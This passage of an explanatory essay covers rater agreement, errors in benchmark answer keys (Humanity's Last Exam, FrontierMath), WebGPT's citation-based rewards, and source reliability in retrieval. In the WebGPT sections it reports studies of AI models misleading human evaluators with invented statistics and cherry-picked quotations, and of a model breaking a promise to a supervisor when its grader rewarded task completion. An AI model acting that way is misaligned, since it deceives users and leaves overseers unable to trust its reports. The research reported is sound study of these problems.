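Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives a(A)² = 0.64, so a(A) is 0.8 and the surgeon's accuracy is 0.9. The lay raters each have an accuracy of 0.7. The same percentages would fit three raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

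The calculation fails when raters share mistakes. Suppose B and C look everything up on the same web page and always give the same verdict, which is still right 70% of the time. Each still agrees with the surgeon 66% of the time, but they agree with each other 100% of the time. The equations then give B and C an accuracy of 100% and the surgeon 66%. The method therefore ranks the best rater worst and overrules the surgeon in every disagreement. Hiring more lay raters who use the same page makes this worse, because their agreement adds no evidence, much as having more followers adds no support for the views of Goldman's guru.

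The agreement figures would not reveal the problem, because three raters with those accuracies and independent mistakes would produce exactly the same pattern. Even a short test with known answers would reveal it, since B and C would get about three in ten questions wrong. The same problem can arise with panels of similarly trained AI judges, and when estimating the accuracy of websites from how often they agree, since websites copy from each other.

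### Humanity's Last Exam

Tests of raters and AI models both need an *answer key*, the stored set of answers used to mark responses. Experts write the keys for the hardest tests, and most people who use a key trust it without checking. Later checks of two such tests found far more errors than users had reason to expect.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions on subjects from ecology to Biblical Hebrew. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. Each contributor supplied an answer and a detailed rationale, along with their name and institution.

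People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields reviewed the questions in two rounds, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. The reviewers mainly checked whether each question fitted the guidelines, for example by having a single, unambiguous answer. Five minutes is not long for a question that typically needs graduate-level expertise, so for many questions they checked only the format, and the answer still depended on its author's word.

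The organisers' selection process also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors were to submit a question only if leading AI models failed it, and software judged failure by comparing the models' answers with the contributor's. If the contributor's answer was wrong, even a model that answered correctly was marked as failing. The filter therefore kept nearly all of these questions, but removed most of those with correct keys because the models could answer them.

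Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to human review because the models failed them. Suppose that the contributors' answers were wrong in only 3% of attempts, a good rate for questions this hard, and that the models were marked wrong on all of them. Then 2,100 of the questions that reached human review, or 16%, would have wrong answers. Contributors could also rework a question until the models failed it, and they might make it ambiguous instead of harder without noticing.

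In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its own agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The more exact figure for contradicted answers is 29%, which includes both incorrect and misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions.

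FutureHouse criticised a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, which decay within milliseconds, and chemists predict that it would be a solid at room temperature. The answer works as trivia because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but a chemist could reasonably reject it. An AI model that rejected it for the same reasons would be marked wrong.

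### What the organisers' 18% covers

The organisers responded with their own check of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. After further review, experts disputed the official answers to about 18% of these questions. For the full public set, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

That estimate comes from a sample that the organisers audited after an earlier audit had led them to remove or revise doubtful questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports that students from top American universities solved the sampled questions in full. It gives the size of each sample as 200, while the earlier paper gives 300. With 200 questions, chance alone could move the estimate by about five points either way. The organisers treated an author's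 low acceptance rate as one warning sign that a question was imprecise. Using contributors' track records to decide which answers to examine seems a better use of trust in the source than accepting an answer because of its author's institution.

Much of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% seems to come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged. If one is enough, the organisers' figure rises to 25%. The organisers argue against that rule because in several cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed and that confirmed the official answer. This is a good argument for having several reviewers, but it doesn't show that the majority is right whenever one person objects, since the dissenter may be the one who knows about the old paper.

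The organisers also say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't easily verify from the literature. A contributor may well know something unpublished, or know that a published result is wrong. But if nobody else can check the answer, everyone who uses the exam is trusting the source for that question. FutureHouse's method has the opposite weakness, because it would count a correct but unpublished answer as wrong if the literature contradicted it.

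### Repairing the exam

A much larger audit came from Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops AI models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and rationale separately, while several AI models attempted each question eight times to show where the official answer looked suspicious. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and a further group of experts made the final decision. The result was:

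| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

More than 27% of the official answers were right, because the 1,143 revised questions include some where only the rationale was faulty, which has no effect on a model's score. Others had errors of notation or formatting. "Uncertain" often means that the subject was hard to adjudicate, since the auditors repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

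The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions were affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points across all the text-only questions, and 38 points on those where the auditors had changed the question or the answer. Since its score on the unchanged questions should have stayed roughly the same, the changed ones must have been about a quarter of the total (10/38 = 26%). Most of the other models' scores imply a similar share. That is still more than the organisers' 15.4%, though it includes questions that were reworded but whose answers may have been right.

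Some of the corrections are straightforward. One question asked where the damage was in a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a loss of function in the nerve that controls most of an eye's movements. The official answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The auditors changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

A question about speculative decoding is more debatable. In this technique, a fast language model drafts the next few words and a stronger one accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of the draft the model should be expected to accept if the same model does both jobs. The official answer was a little less than 1, because the hardware runs the two steps with different routines that round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had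 watched the system run could reasonably prefer the original answer, and I'm not sure a better-qualified auditor would settle the matter. The question needs fixing because it doesn't specify whether it is about the algorithm or the hardware.

Using these corrections to show that models had been underrated is also somewhat circular. The auditors used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs, so the new answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give. Alibaba has an interest in higher scores as well. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the auditors did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about 8 points on the full set, no more than its competitors did.

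### FrontierMath

Mathematics should be easier, since mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether an answer is correct. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, most of them unpublished, with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

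Early human reviews suggested that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correcting, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The first hint of further errors came when Epoch AI found issues with two problems while testing versions of GPT-5.2. It fixed them and credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving both, as reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

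The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

It makes sense that the ranking survived. Every model that solves a problem loses a mark if the key is wrong, so the strong models lose marks together. People who only wanted to know which model was best were not badly misled. The errors mattered much more to supervisors, who need to know how good a model is in absolute terms. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 67% and appear to have a lot of room to improve.

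The early reviews and the later audit may have counted different things as errors, so we can't conclude that human reviewers missed seven out of eight. But the gap is probably too large for different definitions alone to explain. Finding a subtle mistake in a problem that takes days to solve may also take days, and few reviewers will spend that long on a colleague's answer. Voevodsky thought a similar reluctance had let the mistake in his own lemma go unnoticed.

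### When a model disagrees with the key

A model's answer differs from the key, and someone has to decide which to believe. Believing the key is a reasonable default if the model is weak, but becomes less so as models improve. Suppose a share w of the answers in a key are wrong, the model gets a share m of the other questions right, and it always disagrees with the wrong answers. Then by Bayes' rule

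P(key is wrong | model disagrees) = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − m))

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model is 60% accurate, the model's answers to 100 questions will differ from the 10 wrong answers and from 36 of the 90 right ones. The key is therefore wrong in 10 of 46 disagreements, or 22%. The answers of a model that is 95% accurate differ from only 4.5 of the right ones on average, so the key is wrong in 10 of 14.5 disagreements, or 69%.

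| Accuracy of the model | Disagreements per 100 questions | Chance that the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46 | 22% |
| 80% | 28 | 36% |
| 95% | 14.5 | 69% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 92% |

When a model disagrees with an expert-written answer key that is 90% correct, someone who knows nothing else should bet on the model if its accuracy is above about 89%. If the key is only 70% correct, the threshold falls to 57%.

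Disagreements between the model and the key are useful for deciding which answers to recheck, but they don't justify replacing the key with the model's answers. With the 95% model, an expert who rechecks the 14 or 15 disputed answers per 100 will find all ten errors without rechecking the whole key. With the 60% model, the expert would have to recheck 46. This may be partly why audits of expert-written keys have become practical only recently.

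The calculation is weakest in assuming that the model always disagrees with the key's wrong answers. The model may share the expert's misconception, or it may have seen the key during training. Suppose the 95% model repeats half of the key's ten wrong answers. The chance that the key is wrong when they disagree falls from 69% to 53%. More seriously, five wrong answers never come up for review, because the model and the key agree on them. Asking more models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also make the Dawid-Skene method fail.

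Errors in answer keys also distort sandwiching experiments that use an exam key in place of experts. Where the key is wrong, lay people working with an AI model are marked wrong for giving the right answer and marked right for repeating the expert's mistake. Training a model on the same key rewards the same mistakes. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but if many contributors share a misconception, the model can learn it.

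### The case for the experts

I think expert credentials still matter despite the errors these audits found. Experts decided which corrections to accept in *HLE-Verified*, and Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before releasing any corrected scores. A lay reviewer would have had little chance of telling a valid flag from a false one. The audits replaced the word of experts who had not rechecked an answer with the judgment of experts who had, often after an AI model had pointed to the likely problem.

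The error rates also overstate how often experts are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam kept the questions on which its contributors and the AI models disagreed, which are the ones the contributors were most likely to get wrong. As the 3% example showed, contributors who are right 97% of the time could still produce a question set with one wrong answer in six.

It's also usually easier to confirm an error than to find one. A mathematician might need three days to solve a FrontierMath problem but only twenty minutes to confirm that the published solution divides by zero on its second page. Experts can therefore keep correcting answer keys for a while after models surpass them at answering the questions. It's unclear how long, because a model could also propose a false correction that takes three days to refute.

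Even with plenty of time and help, experts do not always reach an answer. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam left 689 questions unresolved, some because the experts disagreed and others because the auditors lacked the necessary specialist. They published these questions with notes on why they were in doubt and what kind of expert might settle them. An ordinary answer key has no place for such notes, and anyone marking a model against the original exam still has to count one answer to each of these questions as correct.

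## WebGPT and rewards for well-cited answers

An answer key only works for questions with a short, fixed answer. Most questions people ask an AI system need a paragraph or more, and no expert has written the correct paragraph in advance. In 2021, OpenAI tried a different way to judge such answers. It trained GPT-3 to browse the web and cite its sources, then asked people to judge whether trustworthy sources supported each answer. A layperson is much more likely to get this right than to judge correctly whether the answer is true.

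Nearly all of the questions in *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical question is why people decided that certain words were "bad".

### From a question to a cited answer

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built a text-only browser for it. At each step the model received a summary containing the question, part of the current page, the passages it had collected and its past actions. It replied with a command, such as running a search on Bing, opening a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The quote command worked only if the passage appeared on the page. The browser then stored the passage with the page's title and domain name. Once the search ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored passages.

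The best version of the system came out of four steps:

1. People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate what they did.
2. Labellers compared pairs of cited answers, about 21,500 times in all, and chose the better one.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer labellers would prefer.
4. For each new question, the system produced 64 answers, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

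The last step, *best-of-64* selection, uses more computing power but leaves the model unchanged. Labellers preferred the selected answers to the imitation-trained model's single answers 68% of the time.

The labellers also preferred the model's answers to those of the people it had imitated, 56% of the time. This suggests that feedback took the model further than imitation alone would have. But the labellers followed the same procedure that had produced the training data, so a model that had only got better at pleasing them would also have scored well. OpenAI's announcement describes WebGPT's factual accuracy as similar to that of the human answers.

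WebGPT's answers beat the highest-voted Reddit answers in 69% of comparisons. These comparisons show little about the value of references, because the researchers removed the references and hired new labellers who had seen only brief instructions.

A test called TruthfulQA came closer to measuring truth. Its questions are prone to answers that repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. A reply of "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people.

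### What the labellers judged

Comparing two answers took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, labellers read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy each reference was, and marked how well supported each claim was. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. They did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. In reaching their verdict, labellers were instructed to consider unsupported claims first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

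Labellers checked the content to judge whether the passage supported the sentence, and used their trust in the source to judge whether the passage was true. Someone marking the abscess answer this way would need to see that the quoted guideline recommends a drain for this patient and to recognise a surgical society as a reliable source, but wouldn't need to know when an abscess requires a drain.

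Very little of this detail reached the model. For most of the project, labellers had to complete the whole procedure for only one comparison in ten. For the rest, they could give only an overall verdict. Training used only that verdict, simplified to better, worse or equal. The researchers tried using some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve the reward model. The trustworthiness ratings therefore had no direct effect on WebGPT, which could learn that a source was bad only from the source's influence on the overall verdict. Two labellers agreed on that verdict just 73% of the time. It is not surprising that Nakano and colleagues report that the model didn't seem to pick up much of the nuance in their rules about sources.

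### Three questions about one answer

One TruthfulQA question asks whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. WebGPT replied that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues present this as one of the system's failures and blame such failures on unreliable sources. Suppose that the answer cited a self-help website. A labeller could ask three questions about it:

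- **Is the quotation real?** The page has to exist and contain those words. WebGPT's quote command guaranteed this, but a model that writes references from memory can invent them.
- **Does it support the claim?** If the website only says that people who picture a goal work harder for it, the quotation is real but doesn't support the answer.
- **Is the source right?** If the website says outright that thoughts make wishes come true, the quotation is real and supports the answer, and the answer is still false.

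A computer program can settle the first question. The second takes careful reading and sometimes technical knowledge. The third is the original question of whether a claim is true, applied to the website instead of the model. WebGPT's labellers answered it by judging whether the source seemed reliable.

A claim can also fail one of these tests and still be true. For example, a correct sentence about abscesses can come with a dead link or a link to an unrelated page.

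### Reasons for references, and three warnings

Nakano and colleagues gave three reasons for judging answers by their references. Labellers' feedback would be more accurate, because it is much easier to tell whether a passage supports a claim than whether a technical or vague claim is true. The feedback would also be less noisy, because labellers agree more often when they follow a clear procedure. Finally, the system would be more transparent, because anyone could follow its search and read the sources.

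They also expected the method to fail eventually. Their main worry was that it rewards a model for references that labellers find convincing, whether or not these fairly represent the evidence. OpenAI's announcement says that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick its sources, and that there were already signs of this. WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed. In a small test, the researchers wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, though the sample was too small to be sure. As a remedy, the researchers proposed debate, with models trained to find evidence on both sides.

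A model can cherry-pick without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose one draft in a hundred makes a false claim and cites a source that the reward model overrates. A system that writes a single draft will give such an answer 1% of the time. If it writes 64 drafts, there is a 47% chance that at least one has this flaw, and the system will return that draft if the reward model scores it highest.

The second warning was that citations make an answer look authoritative, which could lead users to over-rely on a system that still made basic mistakes. The third was that a model able to change the web might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own claim. If it ever happened to do this, training would reinforce the behavior. WebGPT could only run searches and follow existing links, so its developers considered the risk very low.

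### What models learn from approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested something close to the first warning. They trained small language models on standard rewards and measured how well people could judge the models' outputs. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, mostly words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who also had the passage, took up to three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

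Training raised people's approval of the answers but barely improved the answers themselves. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another that had learned from ordinary chatbot users' preferences. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as before, or slightly more, so lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

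The trained model's arguments for wrong answers included invented statistics and quotations, which evaluators found more convincing than the untrained model's inventions. WebGPT's quote command would have blocked the invented quotations. But the trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these caused trouble even for evaluators who checked the passage. Nakano and colleagues had predicted this failure.

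The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length. The reward for programs was also a stand-in for human approval, which a program earned by passing the two simplest tests available. However, a model trained on the correct answers misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training in general.

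WebGPT barely learned what its labellers thought of sources. More recent models seem to be much better at learning what earns a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of the model from each stage on thousands of invented documents about how OpenAI works, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the *grader* (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could only finish its coding task by breaking the promise.

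| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader, and much less on the leaders' wishes. It broke the promise less often after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Documents in which the grader rewarded finishing changed little, because the model had been breaking the promise about as often before it saw any documents.

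The experiment involved code and promises, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. The experiment still gives a reason to expect similar behaviour with references. If a grader only checks that links work and that the pages are on topic, a model like the late one would probably learn to supply such links, but might do little to ensure that the pages support its claims.

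### Whether citations support the sentences they follow

Recent audits of cited answers found roughly that pattern, although they can't show that training caused it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that search the web and write long reports. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the cited claims only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made citations less accurate, by about 42% on average when two leading models went from 2 tool uses to 150. So a user who clicks a few links in such a report and finds relevant pages learns very little about whether those pages support its claims.

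Scores of this kind depend heavily on how researchers count. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives the example of an answer with seven citations, four of which support their sentences, so its *citation accuracy* is 4/7, or 57%. The sources could have supported the answer's sentences in ten places, but the answer cites only four of these, so its *citation thoroughness* is 40%. A model rewarded for accuracy alone can raise its score to 100% by deleting the three bad citations, which leaves the unsupported sentences in place with no citations to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

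AI answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less often, as happened with Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results. The start-up Oumi used AI judges in late 2025 and again in early 2026 to check whether the answers were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. Over 4,326 searches, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model, according to Search Engine Land. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reported. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 54% to 40%.

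A labeller who followed WebGPT's rules strictly would therefore have approved fewer answers from the more accurate system. That may be the right decision for a user who needs to check the answer, but the approval rate would be a misleading measure of whether the system was becoming more accurate. Google called the method flawed and objected to the benchmark that supplied the questions, according to Particle News. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it used its own product to judge whether the pages supported the answers.

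*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that nearly one claim in nine is unsupported, which sounds much milder. Most of the difference could come from counting claims instead of whole answers. If each claim independently has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

### Whether the cited sources are any good

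A cited source can support a claim and still be unreliable. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured support and source quality separately. They questioned four assistants about 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation, such as climate change and the war in Ukraine. They rated sources mainly by the outlet's reputation, and used an AI model to judge whether the cited pages supported each claim in an answer.

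| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Claims that the cited sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% |

Qwen Chat cited credible sources more often than GPT-5 did, but its sources supported fewer of its claims. A developer who measured only credibility or only support would rank the two assistants wrongly on the other measure. Most of the remaining sources had mixed records, and few were known to be unreliable (about 2% for GPT-5).

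The audit also found little sign that the assistants went along with a question's assumptions when choosing sources. Half of the prompts came from an imaginary user who already believed the false claim. GPT-4o's share of unreliable sources was 2.7% for these users and 1.8% for users who wanted to check the claim, but the margins of error overlap, and the other assistants' shares differed even less between the two groups.

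Researchers don't agree on what makes a source good. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 sources cited or returned by 12 systems. GPT-5 came first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro tenth, whereas Vykopal and colleagues had placed Perplexity first and GPT-5 last. The two studies used different questions and different standards. SourceBench marks each page on eight qualities, including a named author with credentials, a respected domain and an uncluttered layout. Several of these are authority cues, and a page can have all of them and still be wrong. On one set of reasoning questions, systems whose sources had better author credentials tended to answer fewer questions correctly, though nine systems are too few to conclude much. One member of the SourceBench team also works for the company behind the search tool that came third.

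A page can also imitate a respectable kind of source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings, audited 168 chatbot answers about American elections. In 48% of them, the chatbot cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had ties to a political group. Only one answer mentioned that such a site was partisan. This fits the second warning, about citations that make an answer look authoritative. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't check the sources carefully.

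### Pages written to be cited

Later evidence on the third warning mostly shows people doing what Nakano and colleagues feared a model might do. On the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sites, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. They point to reports that propagandists flood the web with such pages partly to influence what AI systems retrieve. Ordinary businesses have a similar incentive. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys a growing field of techniques for getting AI systems to cite a page, and warns that a system may cite a page for a claim the page doesn't support.

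AI systems also cite pages that other AI systems wrote. In an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, which *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* summarises, detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But a page that repeats a chatbot's error can later serve as a reference for the same error, even if no model planned it. A reference becomes weaker evidence as it gets easier to find one for a false claim, just as the authority cue became weaker evidence when it spread to false answers during training.

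A developer can stop a model from writing its own references by letting it cite only pages archived before its training began. The model then can't use recent sources, which were part of the reason for giving WebGPT a browser. The restriction also doesn't exclude pages that other people had already written for AI systems to find.

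## Weighing retrieved documents by their source

A system that searches the open web will often fetch pages that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that this happens for a quarter of general questions, even when the question is unambiguous. In ordinary *retrieval*, where a model uses fetched documents to answer a question or check a claim, the software pastes them all into the model's input. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) warns that the model may then rely on an early search result, merge incompatible claims, or give a confident answer that the evidence doesn't justify.

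Favouring the more reliable source can settle only some of these conflicts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives 1998, which is false. Knowing which sources are reliable helps to reject 1998, but a system that also used reliability to choose between 1963 and 1956 would discard a correct answer.

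### Scoring a website by its links or by its facts

Google's PageRank algorithm scores a page by the links it receives, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. The score measures reputation, which often depends on popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that 14 of the 15 celebrity gossip sites it checked had PageRank scores in the top 15% of all websites.

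Dong and colleagues at Google proposed scoring a site by the accuracy of its facts instead. They define accuracy as the probability that a value the site gives for a fact is correct, so a site isn't penalized for covering few facts. Nobody has the correct values for billions of pages, so the method estimates the accuracies and the correct values together, much as the Dawid-Skene method does for raters and answers. Every site starts with the same accuracy, such as 80%. The program uses these accuracies to estimate how likely each value is to be correct, resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

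The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer and n wrong ones, that a site's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, and that sites make their mistakes independently. Every answer starts with a weight of 1. Each site that gives the answer multiplies this weight by

nA / (1 − A)

where A is the site's accuracy. An answer's probability is its share of the total weight. With ten possible wrong answers, a site with an accuracy of 80% multiplies the weight by 40.

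Suppose three websites list the opening years of four bridges:

| Bridge | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Mill | 1954 | 1954 | 1945 |
| Park | 1902 | 1902 | 1920 |
| Quay | 1967 | not listed | 1976 |

At first the two years for the Quay Bridge are equally likely, at 45% each, with the remaining 10% spread over years that no site gives. But site A agrees with site B about the other three bridges, while site C agrees with them about only one. A's estimated accuracy therefore rises and C's falls, which makes A's year more likely than C's.

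| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Chance that the Quay Bridge opened in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| 2 | 85% | 98% | 37% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99% | 27% | 93% |

Now suppose that A and B are right about everything they list, and that a fourth site, D, copies C's list. The sites are split two against two on the Mill and Park bridges, and C and D outvote A on the Quay Bridge. After one round, C and D have an estimated accuracy of 74%, compared with 67% for B and 51% for A. In the next round, the probability assigned to C's wrong years for the Mill and Park bridges rises from 50% to 80%, and further rounds widen the gap. A single copy is enough to make the least accurate site look like one of the best. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but nobody had made the existing methods for detecting copies work for billions of sources.

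### Accurate sites that few people link to

The full system used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion pages. The software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers estimated its mistakes separately to avoid blaming the websites for them. They scored 5.6 million websites.

These scores had almost no relation to PageRank in a random sample of 2,000 sites. All 15 gossip sites were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers examined by hand 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system that used only sites above that threshold would have excluded the other 65.

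A high accuracy score can also mislead. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. Getting such facts right is little evidence that a site is reliable on anything disputed. A site's record is better evidence when the questions it got right closely resemble the new one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to retrieval. Its system estimates each source's reliability by comparing how the sources answer a set of test questions, then gives more reliable sources more weight in a vote. People don't have to check facts by hand, but sources that copy each other could presumably mislead the system just as site D did.

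### Whether models can recognise an authoritative site

A language model may already be able to rate how reputable sites are without a separate score. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* by asking five models to rate websites and comparing the ratings with PageRank. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the PageRank order, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models compared several sites at once, they usually did better with only the domain names than with both the names and text from the pages. The researchers suggest that the text drew attention to style, which is a poor guide to a site's standing.

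They then used the models' ratings to choose documents for 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly with all ten pages, which is not much better than guessing. It scored 52% with only the page it rated most relevant, and 77% with only the page from the site it rated most authoritative. Choosing by authority also gave the best results for the other four models.

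This is a large gain from a very crude rule, since the model chose the page by its web address without reading it. But the test favoured trusting the source, because the researchers picked subjects where low-status sites often give plausible wrong answers and deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRank. With 120 questions, each score could also be off by eight or nine points by chance.

### Filtering, weighting or describing the sources

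Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 classified the results for 611 of the claims as including both supporting and opposing pages, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. The CONFACT dataset contains both the 611 claims and the human-confirmed subset.

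In the plain version, a model received the five passages that best matched the question's keywords and gave an answer. The researchers then tried three ways of using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets:

- **Filtering** removed documents from outlets with low ratings before the system chose the passages.
- **Weighting** added 0.8 times an outlet's credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so passages from credible outlets were more likely to reach the model.
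- **Adding background** left the choice of passages alone but gave the model a description of each outlet alongside its passage.

The table gives results for the 287 claims with a confirmed conflict. The number after the slash is the F1 score averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers, so it is low if a model does badly on either.

| Method | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
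| Filtering | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Weighting | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
| Adding background | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |

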